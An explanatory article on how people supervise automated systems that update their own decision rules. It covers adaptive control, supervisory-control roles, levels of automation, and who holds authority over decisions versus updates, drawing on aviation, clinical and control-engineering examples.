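# Human roles in supervising automated systems that learn and update their decision rules

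## What changes when an automated system learns in operation

An automated system takes readings from its surroundings, computes an action and carries it out without waiting for a person. In most such systems, the rule that turns readings into actions stays as people set it when the system went into service. In others, the system adjusts the rule while running, using the results of its own operation. Engineers began building controllers of this kind for military aircraft in the 1950s. Karl Johan Åström recounts in his lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2020) that the autopilots of the day could not control the new supersonic aircraft satisfactorily under all operating conditions. Software that retrains on new data while in use is another system of this kind.

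A person who supervises a system with a fixed rule has to judge whether the system's actions are good. When the rule can change, someone also has to judge the changes. That may be a different person, who has different knowledge and works on a different schedule.

### A heating controller with two loops

A controller that heats a house might read the room temperature every minute and use a formula to set the opening of a hot-water valve. That formula is its *decision rule*. The term covers whatever maps a system's inputs to its actions, which in other systems may be a set of parameters, a trained model or stored instructions. The cycle of reading the temperature, applying the rule and moving the valve is the *decision loop*.

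Once a week, the same controller uses its records of the past seven days to adjust one number in the formula. This slower cycle, in which results of operation change the decision rule, is the *learning loop*. Each change to the rule is an *update*, whether the controller makes it or a technician types in a new number by hand.

Åström and Wittenmark's textbook *Adaptive Control* depicts an adaptive system as two loops, one around the other. *Adaptive Control — A Way to Deal with Uncertainty* (Åström, 1987) describes the parts. The inner loop consists of the process (here, the house and its radiators) and an ordinary feedback controller. The outer loop adjusts the controller's parameters. Its estimator works out from measurements how the process behaves, and its design calculation turns that estimate into new parameters. Some designs, including the heating controller, skip the explicit model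 of the process and adjust the parameters directly from operating data.

The simplest inner loop is a proportional controller, whose action grows in proportion to the error:

u(t) = −θ y(t)

In the house, y is the room temperature minus the target temperature, u is the valve opening in percent, and θ is the gain. With a gain of 20, the valve opens to 20 percent when the room is 1 °C too cold (y = −1) and to 40 percent when it is 2 °C too cold.

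For the outer loop, a classic choice is the MIT rule, which dates from work on aircraft at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s. The designer specifies how the system ought to respond, and e stands for the difference between the actual and the specified response. The rule then moves the gain in whichever direction makes the square of e smaller:

dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

The term ∂e/∂θ is the amount by which the error changes when the gain changes, and γ sets the size of the steps. The house can manage with a cruder weekly version. Let g be the week's average shortfall in temperature, and let the designer allow a shortfall of 0.5 °C. A higher gain normally makes the shortfall smaller, so the controller raises the gain when the shortfall is too large and lowers it when the shortfall is smaller than it need be:

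new θ = old θ + γ (g − 0.5), with γ = 10

Suppose the house needs the valve 40 percent open in steady winter weather. A proportional controller opens the valve only in response to a shortfall, so the room settles at a shortfall of 40/θ, which keeps the valve 40 percent open.

| Week | Gain during the week | Average shortfall | Update at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 2.00 °C | +15.0 |
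| 2 | 35.0 | 1.14 °C | +6.4 |
| 3 | 41.4 | 0.97 °C | +4.7 |

The fourth week starts with a gain of 46.1. In three weeks the controller has set the valve about 30,000 times and changed its rule three times. If the weather stays the same, the gain will rise slowly towards 80, where the shortfall equals the 0.5 °C the designer allowed.

Suppose the boiler breaks down in the fourth week. The valve opens fully, no heat comes, and the average shortfall is 10 °C. The weekly update raises the gain by 95, to 141. Opening the valve was sensible each time because the room was cold, but the update was a mistake. After the repair, a shortfall of only 0.7 °C opens the valve fully. Since a real house warms up with a delay, the temperature is likely to overshoot and swing. Later updates correct the gain by only about two points a week. A caretaker can close the valve by hand for an evening, but the problem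 will keep returning until somebody resets the gain.

The weekly rule assumes that a higher gain brings a smaller shortfall, which is false when the boiler is dead. Mathematical proofs that adaptive controllers remain stable depend on similar assumptions. Åström lists four for one common class of controller, including that the designer knows the sign of the process's response and that the model inside the controller is at least as complex as the real process. He calls the latter very restrictive, because engineers design almost all control systems from strongly simplified models.

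*Automatic Tuning and Adaptation*, a textbook chapter on industrial controllers, describes a control loop that oscillates because of friction in the valve or motor. Almost all automatic tuning devices respond by lowering the gain, which makes each oscillation longer but doesn't stop it. The solution is to repair the valve, but it takes someone who knows the plant to find that out.

### Kinds of adaptation

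Controllers can change their settings in several ways, and the differences matter for supervision because they affect who starts an update and who sees it.

In *tuning on demand*, a person asks for the update. The standard example is the relay auto-tuner for PID controllers, which are common in industry and act on the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. When the operator presses a button, the device replaces the PID controller with a simple relay that pushes the process alternately up and down by a fixed amount d, which makes the process oscillate. The device uses the amplitude a of the oscillation to compute the critical gain, roughly 4d/(πa), at which the loop would only just keep oscillating. It then calculates new settings from that gain and the period of the oscillation, and switches the PID controller back in. Manufacturers have sold such devices since the early 1980s.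 Some versions can also start a tuning run after an automatic diagnosis, without an operator pressing the button to consent to that run.

*Gain scheduling* uses a table of controller settings. Engineers choose a measurable variable that tracks how the process behaves, such as a factory's production rate, and store suitable settings for each range of it. The controller looks up its settings as the variable changes, so its gain may change from minute to minute. The decision rule, which includes the table, stays the same, and identical readings always lead to identical actions. Learning occurs only if someone updates the table. Åström describes a combined scheme in which the operator requests a tuning run under each new operating condition and the system stores the result. He calls it semi-automatic because the operator decides when to tune.

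Under *continuous adaptation*, the controller continually recalculates its own parameters from regular measurements, without anyone requesting the updates. Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides *Adaptive Control* list ship steering among the real applications. The method suits changes that cannot be predicted from available measurements, such as wear, fouling or unmeasured variation in raw material.

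*Automatic Tuning and Adaptation* recommends constant parameters when the process does not change or the demands on it are modest. When the process changes in a way that a measured signal predicts, the paper recommends gain scheduling, which is simpler than continuous adaptation and performs better and more robustly. It reserves continuous adaptation for the remaining cases. Designers should therefore ask whether a job needs a learning controller before they design human oversight for one.

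In *periodic retraining*, the usual pattern for machine-learning software, the developer collects new data, trains a new version and releases it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which discharged patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95 percent of the time, and over a year the doctor finds that its advice on elderly patients is dependable. The developer then releases a version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor, unaware of the new errors, may take the wrong action for some of these patients.

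The doctor's program is a *frozen system*, meaning that its decision rule cannot change between one approved release and the next. A frozen system may still have learned its rule before release. For example, ACAS X, the newer standard for aircraft collision avoidance, uses weighted risk models produced by machine learning, whereas its predecessor used logic that engineers designed around particular scenarios. In *online learning*, by contrast, updates take effect while the system is in service, without a separate release. The nearest term in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) is "continuous learning", which means incremental training during the operation phase. The definition doesn't specify whether the resulting changes take effect at once or wait for somebody's approval, which a supervisor needs to know.

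The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction in different terms. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. A manufacturer can collect flight data, retrain a learned system and deploy the result, but each new version must go through safety assurance. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regarded that as a research topic and warned that such systems may adapt in ways that degrade their performance.

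### The people involved and the two questions of authority

Five parties recur in the supervision of these systems. The *operator*, in the house the caretaker, watches and directs the system while it runs. The *maintainer*, a heating technician, services the equipment and can reach settings the caretaker cannot. The *developer* builds the system and designs how it learns. The *deploying organisation*, here the housing company that owns the building, chooses to use the system and employs or hires the people who work with it. The *regulator* sets the conditions for selling or running it. Larger undertakings split these roles further. Standards Australia's edition of the ISO/IEC standard, *AS ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023), also has entries for system integrators, data providers, auditors and evaluators.

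Supervising a system that learns involves two kinds of authority. *Decision authority* is the power to make, approve or stop an individual decision. *Update authority* is the power to make, approve, stop or reverse a change to the decision rule. Job titles alone do not show who holds each kind. The supervisory roles that the engineer Thomas Sheridan described include both intervening in a system's actions and teaching it, so one supervisor may hold both.

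Often they are in different hands. The caretaker has decision authority over the valve and can shut it at any time. Nobody approves the weekly change of gain. The developer exercised that authority in advance, by choosing the step size, the permitted shortfall and the weekly interval, and the technician can reverse an update only after noticing it. In the hospital example the doctor makes every decision about a patient, and the developer makes every update. With the relay auto-tuner, one operator runs the process and also decides when to retune it. (Some designs merge the two loops, and then the questions are harder to keep apart.)

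The FAA distinguishes learned AI, whose algorithm is under the designer's direct control, from learning AI, whose algorithm adapts in the operational environment. The distinction is essentially about who or what has authority to update the algorithm.

### Supervising a rule that may have changed

Operators rely on expectations to supervise a system. The caretaker who learned the heating system in its first week expects the valve to be 20 percent open when a room is 1 °C too cold. By the fourth week, the correct opening is 46 percent, and the caretaker may mistake this for a fault and override a valve that is working properly. Having heard that the controller learns, the caretaker may also make the opposite mistake, attributing the wild swings after the boiler repair to learning and leaving them alone.

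Guy Dumont's course slides, *EECE 574 Overview*, quote the control theorist George Zames's distinction between non-adaptive controllers, which rely only on information available beforehand, and adaptive controllers, which also use information that arrives in operation. Good training and a good manual can in principle tell an operator everything that went into a non-adaptive controller's rule, but for an adaptive controller they would also have to include its operating history.

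Bansal and colleagues measured the harm a change of rule can do. They paid online workers to play a game in which a program labelled boxes as defective or not. For each box, the player could accept the program's label or pay for a perfect answer and earn nothing for that round. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents. The program was right 80 percent of the time, so a player who always accepted its labels would earn nothing on average, as would a player who never accepted them. Players could make money only by learning where the program failed, for instance on blue squares.

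After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the program's accuracy to 85 percent. For some players, the improved program failed only on a subset of the old cases, such as small blue squares, and these players earned more. For others, the program began to fail on boxes it had labelled correctly before. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate program, because they had to learn where the new one failed. Their performance later stabilized again.

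The workers had no expertise to draw on, since the researchers had assigned the true labels at random. A doctor who knows the patients might catch some of the new errors, so the size of the loss may not carry over to a hospital, though its cause probably does. When the same researchers retrained ordinary prediction models on more data, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital, accuracy rose every time, yet the new models got many cases wrong that the old ones had got right. Depending on the update, the new model kept between 40 and 76 percent of the old model's correct answers.

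People do not reliably notice such changes on their own. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reviews research on repeated use of AI advice, in which people form beliefs about a system that guide how much they later rely on it. When feedback on performance is scarce, they use rules of thumb that can lead them to rely on the system too much or too little. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling users the model has changed can help repair their trust after a failure.

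Such a notice is easy to provide, and an operator who never receives one has no particular reason to start checking again. But the operator still has to find out which cases have changed. In the box game, finding this out took a period of poorer results after a single update, followed by a long stretch without another. A system that learns continuously may change again before its operator has caught up.

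## The supervisor's roles in supervisory-control theory

The standard account of how a person supervises an automated machine grew out of research on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators work the sensors and mechanical arms of such vehicles. Many undersea jobs differ each time, so fixed automation could not do them, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do them alone. Engineers therefore proposed giving the vehicle a modest computer and keeping a person in charge, an arrangement called *supervisory control*. In a definition from the late 1970s, a device with sensors, actuators and a computer makes its own decisions for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it remotely and intermittently operates it directly or reprograms it.

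SUPERMAN was an experimental mechanical arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that an operator programmed and supervised. To have it take a nut off a bolt, the operator moved the hand to the nut, pressed a button to record the position and entered commands to grip, turn and pull. If the arm met more than a set force when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt and a conditional command sent the arm back to turn it again; otherwise, the nut was free. The operator could interrupt the arm by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick, and could edit the commands later. The arm could continue or stop turning the nut without the operator, but only the operator could change the force limit.

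### Five roles and one learner

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, divide the supervisor's work into five roles:

1. *Planning* is deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop.
2. *Teaching*, or instructing, is programming the plan into the computer.
3. *Monitoring* is watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments, for instance to a target temperature.
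4. *Intervening* is breaking into the automatic loop to start a different task, handle an emergency by hand or make a repair.
5. *Learning* is drawing lessons from experience that improve planning and the other roles.

Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) gives a similar list, but with a separate step for discovering that the machine has failed or finished. It describes the low-level computers in a supervisory-control system as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots".

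The supervisor's roles operate on different timescales. Monitoring and adjustment form a fast inner loop. Intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons from experience take the longest to reach the next plan. Sheridan treats planning and learning as off-line work, done apart from the running process, while monitoring happens as the machine acts. The supervisor can teach in either setting, by programming a task in advance or by reprogramming the machine after interrupting it.

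In this scheme the human does the learning. Experience changes the machine's rule only when a person draws a lesson from it, makes a new plan and enters new instructions. If SUPERMAN kept tugging at nuts that were already loose, the operator had to notice and raise the force limit. Nobody had to assign update authority separately, because the supervisor made every update.

The theory gave the machine a good deal of freedom within its instructions. Sheridan and Hennessy explain that, in the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer acts on new information with only "blanket authorization and adjustment" from the supervisor. That authorisation covers decisions under the current rule, but a machine that learns also needs authorisation to change the rule.

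### The same roles when the machine also learns

A supervisor who plans for a machine with a fixed decision rule chooses the machine's tasks. When the machine learns, someone must also plan its learning by choosing which parts of the rule may change, how fast, and towards what result. In the heated house, the developer did this in advance, and the caretaker who plans the heating from day to day may not know any of the developer's settings. The caretaker's plans can also go out of date as the controller learns, because a decision made in October about how early to warm the hall before a meeting relies on how the controller responded then.

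Teaching becomes less dependable, because the machine can overwrite what it has been taught. Suppose the technician sets the gain back to 20 because the pipes are noisy at higher settings. The average shortfall returns to 2 °C, and the next weekly update raises the gain to 35 again. To make the change last, the technician has to switch off the learning, cap the gain or change the permitted shortfall. Some learning systems can also be taught less directly. AAAI's 2004 workshop *Supervisory Control of Learning and Adaptive Systems* included a paper on programming by demonstration and another on guiding a learning program with advice in ordinary language. People who teach by example or advice do not write the resulting rule themselves, and may not know exactly what it is.

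Bainbridge (1983) argued that monitoring is difficult for operators left responsible for abnormal conditions. If the system learns, they also have to monitor changes in its decision rule. Sheridan and Hennessy expect a supervisor's trust in a system to become more appropriate over time, provided that the system gives reasonable feedback. But if the rule changes, some of the supervisor's experience comes from a rule the system no longer uses.

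Sheridan offers a way to measure this problem. He separates *knowledge*, meaning how specific a person's expectations are, from *calibration*, meaning how well they match the truth. One of his measures of miscalibration is relative entropy:

C = Σ q log₂(q/p)

Here p is the probability the person assigns to each possibility, q is its true probability, and the sum runs over the possibilities. If a doctor correctly believes that 10 percent of a program's errors concern elderly patients and 90 percent concern younger ones, C is zero. If an update then changes the true shares to 80 and 20 percent, C rises to about 2 bits, although the doctor is as certain as before.

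Sheridan also points out that no amount of evidence can revise a belief that starts at zero probability. An operator who is sure that the rule cannot change will therefore attribute odd behaviour to something else, perhaps a broken sensor. Sheridan and Hennessy's report includes a diagram of what the supervisor and the computer each know about the system. According to a note on the diagram, the set of options known only to the computer may grow if the computer is adaptive. If it then uses one of these options without explaining it, the supervisor will take it for an error.

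Intervening can unintentionally teach the machine something. Suppose the caretaker wants less heat for an evening and closes the valve by hand for eight hours in the fourth week, when the gain is 46.1. The rooms average 5 °C below target during that time. The controller includes those hours in its weekly average, so its next update is about two points larger than it would have been, and it learns to heat more strongly. A designer who anticipates this can prevent it by excluding periods of manual control from the records.

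The learning role changes most, because there are now two learners. They work from the same events at different speeds and may learn different things. After the boiler failure, the technician learned that the boiler needed a repair, while the controller raised its gain. This change took effect without anyone planning or teaching it. The supervisor therefore has to learn about the machine's learning as well as about the process. Sheridan and Hennessy, though not writing about this problem, suggest that a system that keeps its operating history can help operators ask what happened and when. For a learning system, that history would have to include the updates.

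### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank's report is also the origin of the best-known scale for dividing work between people and machines. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a later, simplified version of its ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
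| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The person keeps the final say up to level 5, where the computer acts only if the person approves. From level 6 the computer acts by default, and the person can at most veto the action. The US Patriot missile system offers both arrangements. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, whereas in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that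 crews typically left the system in automatic mode. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The radar was known to show false targets, and 15 seconds was too short to rule them out and also check whether an aircraft was friendly, so the veto gave operators little real authority.

A single number for a whole system hides a good deal. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore distinguish four functions, each of which can have its own level:

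- *Information acquisition* covers sensing and filtering. During take-off, some airliners detect an engine fire but hold back the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches a critical speed.
- *Information analysis* covers prediction and the combining of data. One terrain-warning system compares the flight path with a map and colours the ground ahead by its height.
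- *Decision selection* is the choice of an action. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS tells the pilots to climb, for example, which puts it at level 4.
- *Action implementation* is carrying out the choice. TCAS leaves this to the pilots.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) recommend high automation for acquiring and analysing information but only moderate automation for decisions, unless the machine is perfectly reliable. They rely partly on an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people matched friendly units to dangerous enemy targets. Some participants received a plain list of possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others received either a ranked list, the three best pairings or a single recommendation. The computer's advice was right 80 percent of the time in one condition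 and 60 percent in another.

Correct advice made decisions more accurate, and a single recommendation helped most. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the plain list. The harm was greater with the more reliable computer, probably because people who rarely see errors stop looking for them. Crocoll and Coury's earlier study of air-defence targeting also found that wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong information. Designers therefore have good reason to treat information and decisions separately.

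The scale and the four functions both grade authority over decisions, but neither specifies who may change the rule that produces them. The heating controller moves the valve without asking anyone, and its level is the same whether its weekly learning is on or off. Similarly, a hospital program that suggests one prediction to a doctor stays at level 4 after an update that shifts its errors toward elderly patients.

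A designer could assign the learning loop its own level of automation. The heating controller installs its updates without telling the caretaker, so they are highly automated, whereas at the hospital the developer's staff decide on every release. A single level for either system would hide how automated its updates are. An update may also undermine the reasons for choosing a level. Rovira and colleagues fixed the computer's reliability at 80 or 60 percent, but a learning system's reliability can change after the designer has decided how much authority it should have.

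### Adaptive automation and adaptive control

The word "adaptive" causes trouble here because engineers use it for several things. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, set out to sharpen the distinctions between the five terms in his title. He also defined ways in which human supervisors themselves adapt, and proposed separate classifications of adaptive automation for direct control and for supervisory control. The house provides an example of each of the five terms:

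| Term | What it describes | Example in the heated house |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control | A person directs a machine that runs its own decision loop | The caretaker sets the target temperature and checks the rooms |
| Level of automation | How much of a decision the machine makes | The controller moves the valve without asking |
| Adaptive automation | A task changes hands during operation | The controller takes over a hand-operated valve when frost threatens |
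| Allocation authority | Who decides that a task should change hands | The controller, if it takes over unasked |
| Adaptive control | The machine changes how it does the task | The gain rises from 20 to 35 |

Automation can be adaptive without learning. Inagaki shows that designers can write the handovers between operator and machine as simple rules, such as "if the operator's estimated workload falls below a set value, return the task to the operator". As long as nobody changes that value, the same conditions always produce the same handover. Conversely, a learning controller may change its rule every week without any task moving between operator and machine.

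A machine might learn from experience when it should take over from its operator. Its updates would then change who holds decision authority, so whoever controlled the updates would also control part of the operator's job.

### Who should reallocate tasks

Researchers call a system *adaptable* if the person decides when tasks shift between person and system, and *adaptive* if the system decides. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a trade-off between the two. An adaptive system may seem unpredictable to the operator, and experienced operators may resent its authority. An adaptable system is more predictable but gives the operator an extra decision to make, possibly at the busiest moment. William Rouse, an early researcher in the field, argued that people with enough spare capacity to instruct an aid could probably manage without it.

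Parasuraman and others tested one adaptive system in a simulated reconnaissance mission. A single operator identified targets from an uncrewed aircraft, rerouted a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched for changes on a map. In the adaptive condition, the computer took over target identification only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. Operators in this condition noticed more changes than those who got help regardless of performance, and both groups did better than operators without help. The experiment is good evidence for matching help to need, but it doesn't show whether the operator or the system should decide when help is given, because no condition let operators request it.

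Inagaki reviews experiments that more directly compared letting the person or the computer choose when to switch on the automation. The results were mixed. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves. Harris and colleagues found that letting the computer choose worked better when workload could change abruptly. In another of their studies, tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. When Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, they found that very frequent handovers disrupted performance.

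Inagaki's strongest case for machine authority is an engine failure during take-off. The standard rule is to abandon the take-off below a critical speed, V1, and to continue at or above it. The pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop the aircraft. Inagaki's mathematical model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and for losses that depend on the kind of mistake. He compared the expected losses after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the speed is far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

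In existing cockpits, the message "engine failure" means abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after V1, so pilots have to interpret the message under pressure. Inagaki's model implies that keeping the pilot in charge throughout would require a display that shows "go" or "abort". But in his experiments with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with an improved display than when authority was transferred between person and computer.

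Machine authority can also make matters worse when the machine has the wrong goal. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, in which a pilot unintentionally ordered the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. When the pilot tried to continue the descent, the autopilot treated this as a disturbance and pushed harder in the opposite direction. The take-off problem is easier for a computer because the goal is clear, the critical speed is known and there are only two options.

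Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo propose a practical compromise for military systems. Operators would set the conditions for automatic help before a mission. During the mission, the system would ask for permission, or announce an action and carry it out unless the operator objected. Only particular safety responses would start without permission. This seems sensible and is consistent with Inagaki's result, since people decide in advance when the machine may act alone. His argument supports a handover at a point that people have analysed beforehand, but it does not justify letting the computer move that point through its own learning.

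### The dispute over levels

Levels of automation have drawn criticism over decades of use in design. Sheridan noted with concern in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue built around a paper by David Kaber. Kaber's paper records several criticisms, including that some levels should never be used, that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes, and that they do not address the right design question. Kaber also argues that conditional automation of cars, level 3 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' separate scale, should involve more human interaction than that scale provides for, particularly in navigation, monitoring and intervention.

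Another complaint is that a single scale treats control as a fixed quantity, so the person must lose whatever the machine gains. Power steering is a counterexample, because the car does more of the work and the driver has no less control over where it goes.

Defenders can reply that the four-function model already replaced the single number with four, one for each function. Miller and Parasuraman went further by proposing to divide each function into smaller tasks with their own levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens present their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The targeting experiments support at least one prediction drawn from it, that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information.

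The reply works well for the question of how much of a decision to leave to a machine, which is what levels were designed for. It does less to address the complaint about responsibility. Suppose two systems are both at level 5, with an operator who approves every action. Engineers wrote the rule behind the first system's suggestions and tested it before release, but the second system changed its rule last night. Both operators have the same authority over the next action, but the second also needs to know who, if anyone, approved the change.

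## Who may decide and who may change the rules

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for jobs that have little in common. It can mean a worker who labels examples for a program that is still learning or a manager who could in theory overrule a program's hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these jobs by what would happen if the person did nothing.

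### Gates and switches

A person is *in the loop*, and acts as a *gate*, if a decision cannot take effect without their contribution. A person is *on the loop*, and has a *switch*, if decisions take effect by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them, or change the process behind them. A required signature is a gate even if the signer has never refused to sign. On the ten-level scale of automation, the line between gate and switch falls between level 5, where the person must approve a decision, and level 6, where the person can veto it.

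The classification depends on the decision being considered. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver has a gate on lane changes and a switch on routes, but cannot affect an emergency stop as it happens.

Switches also differ in timing. *Synchronous* control lets a person intervene before a decision takes effect. With *asynchronous* control, a person reviews the system's records every day or week and changes its future behaviour, for instance by adjusting parameters or triggering retraining. *Anticipatory* control means setting limits before the system acts, such as the distance at which emergency braking begins. Baum and Laux separate this from ordinary design partly because people can revise the limits after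 watching the system work, so a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design.

Baum and Laux write about decisions, but their test also works for updates. A person has a gate on updates if no new rule can take effect unless that person acts, and a switch if new rules take effect by default but the person can stop, alter or reverse them. The heating technician who resets the gain after a boiler failure uses a switch asynchronously, and one who caps the gain in advance uses it in an anticipatory way.

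Applying the test to both decisions and updates shows that the two kinds of authority overlap. Asynchronous and anticipatory control both change how the system will handle later cases, often by changing its decision rule. For example, a driver who alters the braking distance is making an update. To separate the two, it helps to count changes to the rule as control over updates, and to count control over decisions only where a person can intervene in an individual decision before it takes effect.

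Baum and Laux reserve the term *human overseer* for a person who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Having the authority to approve or stop what a system does isn't enough, since someone can click "approve" on everything without overseeing it. People who take part in a process every day may also lose the distance they need to judge it, so Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent should review patterns across many decisions.

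### Nine combinations

Three possibilities for decisions and three for updates give nine combinations. Several familiar systems fit some of them, and three more examples help fill the rest.

According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent, Claude Code, starts each session by reading the user's written instructions and its own notes on the user's corrections. The agent writes these notes by default, but Engineer's Codex's *DevTools Summary* lists three ways to turn them off. If a programmer who works alone turns them off, no change to the stored instructions takes effect without that programmer's approval. If the notes stay on, the agent can add to them without approval, and the programmer's only control is to turn them off.

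The program CURATE.AI recommends drug doses for a single patient and revises its estimate of that patient's response as new results arrive. In *Personalized dose selection for the first Waldenström macroglobulinemia patient*, Blasiak, Tan and colleagues (2024) report on two years of its use in a trial. Doctors prescribed every dose, and the trial team could leave results out of the program's updates.

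The best example of a system without human control is a simulation. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) used hospital records to study a program that predicts which intensive-care patients will die within 48 hours. If such a program wrongly predicts death, clinicians may move the patient to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The records then make the prediction look correct. In the worst case they simulated, every false alarm became a recorded death, and the program retrained on the records each year. Its real performance declined, but it could still look stable when measured against the corrupted records.

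The same system can belong in different cells for different people, so each cell of the table names a person or a team.

| | Gate on updates | Switch on updates | No control over updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate on decisions** | A programmer approves each of an agent's edits and writes all its stored instructions | The CURATE.AI trial team prescribes each dose and can exclude results from an update | A doctor acts on predictions from a program that the developer retrains |
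| **Switch on decisions** | A factory operator can take over a valve by hand, and the controller retunes only when the operator presses a button | The heating technician can close the valve, reset the gain or turn off the learning | The caretaker can close the valve but cannot reach the gain |
| **No control over decisions** | A car owner cannot interrupt an emergency stop but sets the distance at which braking begins | Staff at a video site cannot check each recommendation but can restore an earlier version of a program that updates itself | Nobody corrects either the predictions or the updates in Adam and colleagues' worst case |

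A person can move along a row without noticing any change in their daily work. The programmer approves edits the same way whether the agent's notes are on or off. The bottom row can also look weaker than it is, since the car owner's one setting affects every later emergency stop.

Control over decisions can improve the updates indirectly. Adam and colleagues compared two programs. The first had a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, but half of its false alarms were corrected at random before they entered the records as deaths. The second had a rate of 10 percent and no corrections. Both put about the same number of errors into the records at first, yet the first program deteriorated less. The researchers attribute this to the random corrections removing mistakes of every kind, whereas the lower false-alarm rate removed only borderline ones. Doctors don't correct errors at random, so the benefit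 in a hospital could be larger or smaller.

### A doctor who approves every dose

The person in the top right cell seems to have a lot of authority. Suppose a program recommends doses of a blood thinner, a doctor must approve each one, and the program retrains itself every night. On Monday, it recommends 5 mg for a patient and the doctor agrees. On Tuesday, it recommends 7 mg for another patient with the same age, weight and test results.

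The doctor can refuse the program's 7 mg recommendation and prescribe 5 mg, but that protects only the current patient. The doctor can't restore Monday's rule, so the program will make the same recommendation to a colleague on the next shift if a similar patient comes in.

It may also be hard to tell whether refusing is right. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term *update opacity* for cases where even experts who inspect a system cannot explain why it now gives a different answer to the same input. The new dose may reflect better evidence or a fault in last night's training. Common explanation tools offer little help because they estimate which inputs mattered to today's recommendation, not how the reasoning has changed. Developers could issue an "update card" with each new version, listing changes in its performance and known limitations. Hatherley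 doubts that anyone could maintain such cards for a system that changes every other day, and the dosing program changes daily.

Experts also change their minds, and medical authorities revise guidelines without every doctor knowing why. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent revisions of the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. Hatherley argues that a program's updates differ because a doctor can ask a colleague to explain a change of view, and because a program may affect far more patients than one colleague does. This argument is weaker for guidelines, which doctors cannot question directly. Still, an identifiable group wrote and approved the revised guideline, while nobody approved the new dosing rule.

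A gate on decisions also does nothing for cases that never reach it. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated an update to a program that predicts, three hours after a patient arrives at an emergency department, whether the hospital will admit that patient. The original program used measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the update added laboratory results, which only some patients had by then. They tested both versions on records from a set of 78,475 visits, and each version flagged the 20 percent of visits with the highest predicted risk.

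The updated program caught more of the admitted patients overall, but among those without laboratory results it caught only 4.2 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for a version retrained on the old measurements. At a second hospital the figures were 4.9 and 22.6 percent. A clinician who reviewed everyone on the new list would not see the problem, because the missed patients would be further down. Using separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results recovered most or all of the loss with almost no downside. But changing the thresholds is itself an update, so the clinician who reads the list would have to persuade someone else to make it.

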